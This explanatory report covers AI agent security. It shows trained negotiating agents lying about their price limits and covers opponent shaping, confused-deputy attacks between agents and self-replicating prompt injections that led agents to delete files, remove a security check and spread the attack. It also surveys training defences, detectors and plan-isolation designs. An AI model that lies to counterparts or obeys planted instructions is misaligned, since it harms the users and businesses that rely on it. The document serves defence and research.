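A business may be able to exploit a customer's agent just by answering first, even if it negotiates poorly. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft Research in 2025, customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

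### When hard bargaining becomes exploitation

Holding out for a good price is a normal part of bargaining, and a buyer who pays $32.50 for something worth $38.37 still gains from the sale. A high exploitability figure doesn't show whether the price was unfair. The figure also depends on the baseline. Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.408, which was more than double what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer but less than the 0.5 an even split would have given.

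An adversary's tactic exploits a flaw in the agent if it would fail against a competent negotiator with the same limits. If it would still work, the advantage probably comes from the adversary's bargaining position, as when a seller with the last available ticket can charge anyone a lot. The April buyer's reward fell by almost half when GPT-5.4 replaced the familiar seller on the same products, which suggests that much of the buyer's success came from the familiar seller's weaknesses.

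The trained agents also made false claims. The buyer with a $56 budget claimed that $30 was its limit. The seller of the stroller caddy told buyers that it couldn't go below $34.99, although its cost was $18.75, and then accepted $32.50. People often bluff about their limits this way, and experienced negotiators expect it. Lying about the product's condition would be harder to excuse, because the other side has to rely on that information.

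Neither reward penalises any of these kinds of falsehood. If inventing a rival offer got a better price, training would make the agent more likely to do it. A developer who wants an honest negotiator would have to add honesty to the reward, which is difficult because a program can check a price much more easily than whether a claim is true.

A company can train its sales agent by having it practice against the model its customers use, and the customers may never find out. This is more serious than ordinary haggling, and closer to what people usually mean by exploitation than a tough opening offer is, even if both lead to the same price.

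### Shaping an opponent that learns

The agents in both bargaining studies faced opponents with fixed weights. If the opponent keeps learning, an adversary can also influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with pairs of agents built on Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters.

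An ordinary learner in their experiments plays a game for 20 rounds, adjusts its weights to earn more, and plays again. It treats the other player as part of the environment. The shaper plays through five of these 20-round episodes before it updates its own weights. It receives the moves from the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes, and training maximises its total payoff over the whole period:

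*J* = *r*_1 + *r*_2 + … + *r*_100

The opponent updates its weights several times during those 100 rounds. The shaper is therefore rewarded for early moves that change how the opponent plays later, even if those moves score poorly themselves. An agent that updated after every episode would have less reason to make such sacrifices.

They tried this in three competitive games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and it is a disaster for both if neither swerves. The table gives the average payoff per round after training:

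| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated just often enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated less. By the end, the opponent, which was being trained to raise its own payoff, was getting 0.10 a round, although it could have secured about 1 by always defecting.

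In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails at random can't lose on average, yet the shaper's opponent lost nearly every round. Its moves must have become almost perfectly predictable. When two ordinary learners played chicken, one always ended up going straight and the other swerving, but which one swerved varied from run to run. The shaper became aggressive early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve.

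Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the earlier moves, without training it as a shaper. It didn't get the same results as the shaper, so the shaper's advantage didn't come only from having more information.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone. Two ordinary learners usually settled for hares and earned 1.30 each on average. When one was a shaper, both learned to hunt the stag and earned 3.96.

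These games differ greatly from the situations a web agent faces. The players chose between two one-word moves and couldn't talk to each other. Most web agents also don't update their weights after each conversation, so an adversary couldn't shape them in quite this way during a single negotiation. The risk would be greater if a developer trained an agent on records of its dealings with outsiders. A seller who dealt with the agent often enough could then influence the next version, for example by rewarding it with a quick sale whenever it accepted a high price. Nobody has shown this happening with a released agent.

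### Borrowing another agent's authority

An agent that can't do something itself may be able to ask another agent to do it. In a 2026 demonstration by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, OpenAI's browser agent could not complete a purchase, but Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus completed it instead. Press accounts of the demonstration differ, so the details are less certain than this outcome.

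Rufus acted as a confused deputy. A limit on what a browser agent may buy doesn't automatically cover what it may ask another agent to buy. On the browser agent's side, the crucial step can look like typing a message into a chat box. The shop receives that message from a customer's account and can't easily tell whether the customer or a hijacked agent typed it. Each company could have sensible rules for its own agent that still fail to cover requests from one agent to the other.

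GPT-Red exploited a similar gap when it posed as a trusted administrator to Vendy, the AI-run vending machine. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

In both cases, the second agent needed better evidence of who was asking and what they were allowed to ask for. Making it more sensitive to odd wording might not have helped, because a request to buy something or cancel an order is normal when it comes from an authorized person.

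### Attacks that copy themselves

Agents that write messages can also pass an attack on. If a planted instruction gets an agent to include the same instruction in its next email, the recipient's agent may read it and do the same. The instruction then spreads from agent to agent like a computer worm.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) describes Morris II, a prototype AI worm named after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants in two ways. Some assistants store incoming messages in a database and look up relevant ones when they write a reply, so a malicious message can get into later replies. Others decide what to do next based on the model's output, so a message that controls the output can also control whether the assistant forwards it. In one test, the researchers hid the instructions in an image attached to an email. The assistant processed the email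 automatically, so the recipient didn't have to click on anything.

In those experiments, people designed the self-copying text. On 25 September 2026, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", OpenAI disclosed that automated attackers had also found such texts. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June. The injection had to make the agent do something for the attacker, and OpenAI had added the goal of making the agent repeat the injection where others could read it.

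The attackers managed this in several simulated settings:

- **Email.** A user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session. The email gave the agent a plausible administrative reason to quote the whole message in its reply, which carried the injection to the recipient. It also got the agent to reply in Spanish.
- **Files.** A false system warning in a set of data led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file.
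- **Code.** A fake note, made to look like the agent's own summary of its earlier work, led it to remove a security check from a build script (a program that assembles software) and reproduce the attack.
- **Slack.** A series of messages gradually drew an agent away from its task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

The email example is worrying because the copying looks normal. People often quote earlier messages in replies, and the user might see nothing strange except the language. A rule that stopped agents from repeating any outside text would also stop them from forwarding an email or quoting a customer's question.

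The attacks worked on fairly capable models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the agent in the Slack example ran on GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also found that attack. In the email and file examples, the attacker and the target were both based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

OpenAI has not shown a worm spreading, though. In its published examples, a single agent copied the injection once. Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools it used for training and testing. The attack would continue only if the recipient also used an agent, that agent read the message, and the same text worked on it.

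A simple calculation shows what would matter. Suppose that each affected agent sends the injection to *n* recipients, and that each recipient has a probability *q* of using an agent that reads the text and copies it. On average, one affected agent leads to

*m* = *n* × *q*

more. If *m* is below 1, the attack tends to die out. If it is above 1, it can grow until it runs out of new agents to reach. With 20 recipients and a *q* of 4%, *m* is 0.8. With a *q* of 10%, *m* is 2, and five rounds of copying would turn one affected agent into an average of 32 new ones in the last round alone. An attack that fails nine times out of ten could therefore still spread.

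Nobody has published a measurement of *q* for released agents, and these examples assume *q* stays the same every round. In practice, *q* would fall as the attack reached people who don't use agents, and a developer who noticed the attack could update all its agents. But *q* could stay high for longer if many people in one company used the same agent and wrote to each other often.

OpenAI now gives GPT-Red self-replication as one of its goals, so that future OpenAI models train against such attacks. This should lower *q* for those models, but it doesn't change *n*, which depends on how many messages an agent can send before a person has to approve them.

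## Training agents and detectors to resist attack

An attacker hijacks an agent by getting it to read a planted instruction and then follow it. Developers can train the agent's model to disregard such instructions, and they can add a detector that checks each page for attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist attacks through self-play, which was very expensive. Most research groups use much cheaper methods.

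### Which instructions outrank which

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposed ranking instructions by their source. The developer's general instructions come first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

To teach this, developers take an ordinary request with a document attached, insert a conflicting instruction into the document, and train the model to respond as if the instruction weren't there. The input must also show where each piece of text came from. Meta SecAlign, for example, gives untrusted data its own message type, which only helps if the scaffold labels everything correctly.

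Meta SecAlign also replaces the ranking with the simpler rule that the model should use outside data as information but never follow instructions in it. That rule doesn't suit every web page. An agent buying concert tickets may have to follow the ticket seller's instruction to confirm an email address. A ranking would allow this because the instruction doesn't conflict with the user's request.

### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

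SecAlign and its successor, Meta SecAlign, use direct preference optimisation, which AdvAgent used to train an attacker. Each training example contains a request, some data with a planted instruction, and two answers. The good answer, *y*⁺, does what the user asked, and the bad answer, *y*⁻, does what the planted text asked. If π_0 is the original model and π_θ is the model in training, the loss to minimise is

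−log σ(β·Δ), where Δ = log [π_θ(*y*⁺) / π_0(*y*⁺)] − log [π_θ(*y*⁻) / π_0(*y*⁻)]

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed weight. The loss shrinks as Δ grows, so training makes the model favour the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the original model did.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied this method and two others to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They attacked each version on SEP, a benchmark of requests with accompanying text, and on AgentDojo. On SEP they used fixed templates and PISmith, the reinforcement-learning attacker from Yin and colleagues. They trained a new PISmith attacker for each version and gave it ten attempts per case.

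| Defence | ASR on SEP, fixed attacks | ASR on SEP, PISmith | ASR on AgentDojo, fixed attack | Benign utility on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

Meta SecAlign did not reduce benign utility and stopped most of the fixed attacks, but it was almost useless against PISmith. *The Attacker Moves Second* had found a similar gap with a different base model.

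### Scoring an answer word by word

The GRPO version learned from a single reward per answer, based on whether a judge model classified the answer as following the planted instruction. It resisted PISmith better, but benign utility fell by 10 percentage points.

Peng and colleagues think the problem with both methods is that they treat an answer as a single unit, although one answer can include what both the user and the attacker asked for. In one example, the user wanted an explanation of biodiversity and the planted text contained an instruction to add a sentence about winter. The Meta SecAlign and GRPO versions both wrote a good explanation and then added the sentence, and a single score can't reward the explanation while penalising the addition.

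SecOPD therefore scores every token. The model in training answers the request with the planted instruction present. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the same request without the planted instruction and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The score for token *z*_t is

*A*_t = log π_teacher(*z*_t | clean input) − log π_θ(*z*_t | attacked input)

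where both models also take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. Suppose the model in training gives the word "winter" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005. The score is log 0.01, or about −4.6, so training makes the word less likely. Both models would find most words of the explanation about equally likely, so those words score close to zero. The teacher can't follow the planted instruction because it never receives it. A released agent has no such teacher, because nobody can supply it with a clean copy of each page.

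Peng and colleagues found that SecOPD cut PISmith's success rate to 9.0% while leaving average performance on seven utility tests unchanged. As a side effect, the model learns to reason as though no attack were present, so its reasoning contains no warning that a monitoring system could detect.

However, the 9.0% comes from single text answers, and AgentDojo's 4.7% from a fixed template. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on other models beat the SecOPD model in 87.1% of AgentDyn cases with ten attempts. SecOPD's robustness on SEP didn't carry over to an agent calling tools.

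### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained small tool-calling agents in four steps:

1. They took records of successfully completed tasks and inserted malicious instructions into about half of the tool outputs.
2. At each step, they sampled three actions from the untrained agent, some of which followed the attacker.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared these actions with the correct one and wrote a short reflection. It restated the user's goal, identified any attack and explained what could go wrong if the agent took the bad actions.
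4. They trained the agent to write the reflection and then take the correct action.

Training uses ordinary imitation. The loss is −log P(*C*, *a* | *H*), where *H* is everything that has happened so far, *C* is the reflection and *a* is the correct action.

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the method reduced the ASR from 7.6% to 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. Benign utility rose from 27.8% to 37.1% for Llama but fell from 60.8% to 51.6% for Qwen. Llama was already poor at these tasks, so it may have benefited more from the examples of competent tool use.

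Wang and colleagues then trained RL-Hammer attackers against each agent on InjecAgent. The attackers' final attack success rate (ASR) was below 20% against the self-reflecting agents and above 60% against Meta SecAlign. The comparison of actions seems to matter most. When the researchers removed it but kept the rest of the reflection, the final ASR against the Qwen agent rose from 17.0% to 65.0%. The agent also has to reason before it acts. With reasoning turned off, the ASR against it on AgentDojo rose from 1.1% to 14.3%.

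InjecAgent tests only single decisions, and the agents trained on just 38 malicious goals. AgentDyn would be a harder test.

### Keeping the model's internal state unchanged

Activation consistency training works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Its aim is to make the model's internal state just before it answers the same as it would have been without the attack. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, write the loss as

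L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖*h*_θ(attacked)[ℓ, *t*] − *h*_0(clean)[ℓ, *t*]‖²

where ℓ runs over the layers, *h*_0 comes from the original model and *h*_θ from the model in training. The positions *t* are the roughly six tokens at the end of the input that are the same with and without the attack, mostly markers that open the model's turn. The method needs no example answers. This makes it cheap for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before answering.

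Shah and colleagues compared activation consistency with training models to copy the original model's full answer to the clean input. Both methods reduced the ASR of fixed attacks to nearly zero on three of five models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the copying method did better on one set of fixed attacks, with an ASR of 4.4% compared with 29.6% for activation consistency. But it did worse when they trained an attacker against each version, with an ASR of 57.4% compared with 37.0%.

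Trained attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models, and neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B well. Shah and colleagues report only small losses of general ability in most cases, slightly larger for activation consistency. They tested single answers, not agents, and the trained attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, so the results are weak evidence about a browser agent working through several pages.

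### Detectors for web pages

Perplexity's BrowseSafe, an early detector for browser agents, reads a page's text and code. Its developers built a collection of 14,719 pages containing artificial attacks and harmless text that could look suspicious. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, expanded this to 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains an attack. Most of the attacks were ones that a released browser agent had encountered.

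The pairs prevent a detector from taking a shortcut. If attacked pages were mostly forum posts and clean ones mostly news articles, a detector could score well by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Besides the usual penalty for wrong classifications, the loss includes the term

λ · softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

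where *f* is the detector's score, *x*⁺ is the attacked page and *x*⁻ is its clean twin. The term is small when the attacked page scores higher than its twin by more than the margin *m*, and λ sets how much it counts.

Here are the results on 9,175 pairs kept out of training, with two general-purpose models for comparison. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

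| Detector and input | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, page code | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, page as plain formatted text | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, page code | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, page code | 80% | 4.0% |

These scores are weak evidence of performance in languages other than English, because 8,350 of the 9,175 test attacks contain English. The collection also started from pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, so it probably underrepresents attacks that evade both. Attacks also keep changing. Chen and colleagues had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

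One test placed the detector in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and used an attacker that adapts. After each failed attack, one language model studied what went wrong and another rewrote the attack. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but with up to 64 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 84.2% of cases, compared with 93.6% without the detector. The detector made more difference when the attacker had eight attempts, reducing the success rate from 78.9% to 60.4%. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

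In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads the page's code, a screenshot and the user's request together. They first trained it on about 177,000 attacked and harmless examples. They then added attacks on the detector itself, because planted text can be written to make the detector classify the page as safe. Finally, they had a language model attack the detector, using a record of which attacks had worked, and retrained the detector on the attacks it missed.

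The second stage raised the share of attacks that the larger version of WARD caught on one benchmark from 17.3% to 100% when the page also contained a fake verdict in the detector's own output format.

WARD also caught every attack on four benchmarks from outside its training data, including EIA and WASP. When Cao and colleagues ran BrowseSafe's original detector on the same benchmarks, it caught 94.8% of the EIA attacks and 66.7% of the WASP attacks, but none on the two benchmarks of visual attacks. In a separate test with text tasks such as summarising documents, an adaptive attacker succeeded against WARD about 3% of the time. However, WARD's creators ran all the tests, and neither test of adaptive attacks involved an attacker trained against WARD through reinforcement learning.

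### A hundred false alarms for each attack

About half the examples in these detectors' test sets are attacks. Attacks are presumably much rarer on the web, so a detector that performs very well in testing can still raise mostly false alarms there.

Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pages, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 pages, which is 9,999 false alarms, or about 101 for each real attack. The probability that a flagged page is malicious is

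99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of attacks caught. Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the ratio of false alarms to real attacks, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would improve it tenfold. At its published rates for page code, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 138 false alarms for each real attack. WARD would raise about 25, based on a test of ordinary browsing in which it flagged about 0.25% of harmless steps.

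Running a second detector on the flagged pages could help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it also caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, it would leave about 100 false alarms and 98 real attacks. In practice, both detectors may well wrongly flag some of the same harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Blocking the page can ruin the user's task. Warning the agent's model is less disruptive, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to fool. Chen and colleagues found that models can follow planted instructions even on pages they identify as attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to check it separately.

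### The rates Anthropic has published

Anthropic uses both approaches in Claude for Chrome. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, describes using reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. Detectors also scan untrusted content, and the system adjusts the model's behaviour when they find a suspected attack.

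Anthropic measured these defences with its own adaptive attacker, which combines techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

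The improved safeguards helped more than a better model did. Sonnet 4 with the safeguards was much safer than Opus 4.5 without them. But the percentages are averages over individual attacks, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could be much higher.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates are lower because the successes cluster in certain cases.

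Later figures come from different tests. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 are for an agent using a graphical interface, which isn't necessarily a browser. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

For Opus 4.8, the reported success rates for browser attacks are 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat reports that in the coding tests, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan's Shade tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The browser figures are second-hand and don't include the number of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.5. The rise from 8.0% to 31.5% could reflect a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model. If the figures are right, almost all the protection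 came from the safeguards, and a developer who uses the model without them would not get that protection.

In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says the model improved on Opus 4.8 more in resisting prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. The card gives an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's more general test, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

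### A closing gap or familiar attackers

Opus 5's result of zero can be cited as evidence that the gap is closing, as The Decoder does in its headline. The comparison with Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test is also fairly good evidence, because both models faced the same number of attempts. Peng and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that developers can't rely on the model itself to be secure.

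A sceptic would say that developers have mostly learned to stop the attackers they test against. Anthropic's attacker for Opus 4.5 used techniques already known to work, and the company said that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. It also called a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk". Even if Opus 5's 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios would extend to about 2.8%. The sample isn't random, because real attackers look for the weakest case.

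Chen and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They tried attacks from their collection on seven models, first unchanged and then with up to 64 attempts at rewriting. Unchanged, the attacks succeeded in at most 4.0% of cases. Rewriting raised this to 95.4% for Kimi K2, 92.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The low starting rates were therefore a poor guide to the risk. But the models differed greatly under the same adaptive attack, so some are harder to exploit. For goals that required changing something, such as a file or a message, the rate against Sonnet 5 was 7.9%.

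The falling rates probably mean that attackers now need more attempts, more skill or more training, but the best available attack may still succeed. Developers could make the trend easier to judge by testing every model with the same attacker and number of attempts, and by also letting outsiders train a new attacker against each model.

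## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If the best available attack may still succeed, developers also need to limit what it can achieve. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. It recommends restricting those tools with ordinary program code, which planted text can't override.

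The main designs keep text written by strangers away from the agent's important decisions. They set the plan before the agent reads the text, have a separate model read it, or label the text so that a program can track where it goes.

### Fixing the plan first

Normally, any page a web agent reads can change what it does next. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent receives the user's request and lists its actions before opening anything else. For the out-of-office reply, the plan might be to read the latest emails, write the note and switch it on. An email with instructions to resign can't add a step, because the program carries out only the steps in the plan.

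*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies this to an email assistant and says the assistant should remain useful for most tasks if its plans can be flexible enough. The plan doesn't protect what the assistant writes, though. If the user asks for a reply to a stranger's email, text in that email can still change the reply's content.

### A planner that never reads the page

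In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that two well-known systems, CaMeL and FIDES, use this pattern. CaMeL comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Its planner writes the whole plan as a program before observing anything, and an interpreter then runs the program and enforces limits on access (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). FIDES calls its planner again at each step but hides untrusted tool outputs from it.

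CaMeL's design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning the agent takes only the actions in the plan, under the conditions that the planner set. This holds even if malicious text fully deceives the quarantined model, so an attacker that learns to write more persuasive text still cannot add an action, however long it trains.

The guarantee doesn't cover the values that the quarantined model returns. *Design Patterns* warns that if that model drafts an email, an attacker could use the draft to carry private data or a new injection to the user's coworkers.

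### Labelling data by source

FIDES also tracks where data came from and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, who built it at Microsoft, give each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

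readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two kinds of rule. A consequential action, such as a payment, must result from a decision based only on trusted data. A message may go out only if

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

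so a web page that isn't a permitted reader of the user's tax documents can't receive them.

Labels spread, so if the planner reads a single untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is also labelled untrusted, and it can no longer make payments. To avoid this, FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only trusted results.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. For example, it should create a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can query the quarantined model about the variable and allow only a fixed set of answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is too little to convey a new instruction. A developer may decide that the planner can safely act on such an answer, although an attacker could still cause a wrong "yes".

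The labels don't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent books a hotel only when the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, the hotel learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing every such leak would block too many useful actions.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o1 completed:

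| Setting | No protection | Rules added to an ordinary agent | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted text made the rules interfere much less with the agent's work in three of the four settings. Many of the remaining banking failures were by design. In these tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules blocked most banking actions once the planner had read the file.

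In the security test, which used GPT-4o, a fixed attack succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never against FIDES with its rules on. These counts leave out attacks that only changed what the agent wrote, such as a planted hotel recommendation, because FIDES isn't designed to stop them.

Testing with a fixed attack is less of a weakness here than in tests of trained models, because the rules don't depend on how an attacker words the text. The labels are a bigger concern. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, but the developer of a real agent has no such list and must work out which fields strangers can control.

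### "Pay the invoice in my inbox"

With FIDES, this request would go roughly as follows:

1. The planner receives the request and a list of tools, and asks for the recent emails.
2. The email tool returns them. FIDES labels their contents untrusted and gives the planner variable names in their place.
3. The planner has the quarantined model find the invoice and put its account number and amount into two new variables.
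4. The planner calls the payment tool with those variables.
5. Program code checks the call against the rules, and the payment goes through if it passes.

Suppose the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. The quarantined model may accept the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding anything. The planner never receives the instruction, so the attack fails.

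An attacker could send a genuine-looking invoice that contains the attacker's own account number but no planted instruction. The quarantined model would read the number correctly, and the planner would already intend to make a payment. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES's payment rule checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but did not check where the account number came from, so it would let the money go to the attacker.

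Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which every value in the payment must be trusted. It would stop the false invoice, but it would stop genuine ones too, because their account numbers also arrive by email:

| What the email contains | Rule ignores the source of the account number | Account number must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine invoice | Agent pays the supplier | Agent can't pay |
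| A genuine invoice and an instruction to forward documents | Agent pays the supplier and forwards nothing | Agent can't pay and forwards nothing |
| An invoice with a false account number | Agent pays the attacker | Agent can't pay |

The second row assumes that the planted text doesn't also make the quarantined model report a different account number. If it does, the result is the same as for a false invoice.

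To pay the right person, the system needs to get the account number from somewhere other than the email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, which asks the user for a critical value if neither the request nor a trusted source supplies it. This works if the user looks up the supplier's number in an old bank statement, but not if they copy the false number from the email.

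### Why the web is harder than an inbox

A payment tool has a known function and separate inputs for the recipient and the amount, so a program can check each of them. But a click on a screen could log the user in, delete a file or confirm a transfer, and a program can't determine which from the click alone.

The next step on a website also often depends on what the page contains, such as a cookie banner, a login screen or a sold-out product. CaMeL's planner can't see the page, so Foerster and colleagues had it write a branch in advance for each situation it could predict. While the plan runs, the quarantined model checks the screen for a cookie banner, for instance, and the interpreter follows the branch that matches the result.

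Plans for tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses Chrome and ordinary desktop programs, had an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends its planner the full history at every step.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 of the OSWorld tasks without protection. With CaMeL, it completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. The higher rate is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, and few users would want an agent to try a purchase five times. Agents using CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn.

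A branching plan also allows a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker changes the page so that the quarantined model gives a false report and the interpreter takes the wrong branch. In one demonstration, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. Since the plan included closing cookie notices, the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and asking a second model to check the first one's answers didn't reliably stop it.

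COBRA deals with this by setting limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and what values it may send. It checks the requests that leave the browser, since these show what a click actually does. Zingrillo and colleagues report that none of the 199 attacks in their own benchmark succeeded against COBRA. Of the 74 attacks they could also run against other agents, 94.4% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 89.5% against one with only a separate planner. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, and those are the actions COBRA blocks.

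COBRA's results on WASP are more informative. When COBRA was given only a list of the sites the agent was allowed to contact, it blocked all five attacks that involved another site, but all 14 attacks within the same site succeeded. For instance, a user who wants to comment on a GitLab issue has to let the agent contact GitLab, where a planted instruction can get the agent to add a key that gives an outsider access to the user's code.

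When given a list of approved operations for each site, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. It could not block two other WASP attacks because they depended on the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post.

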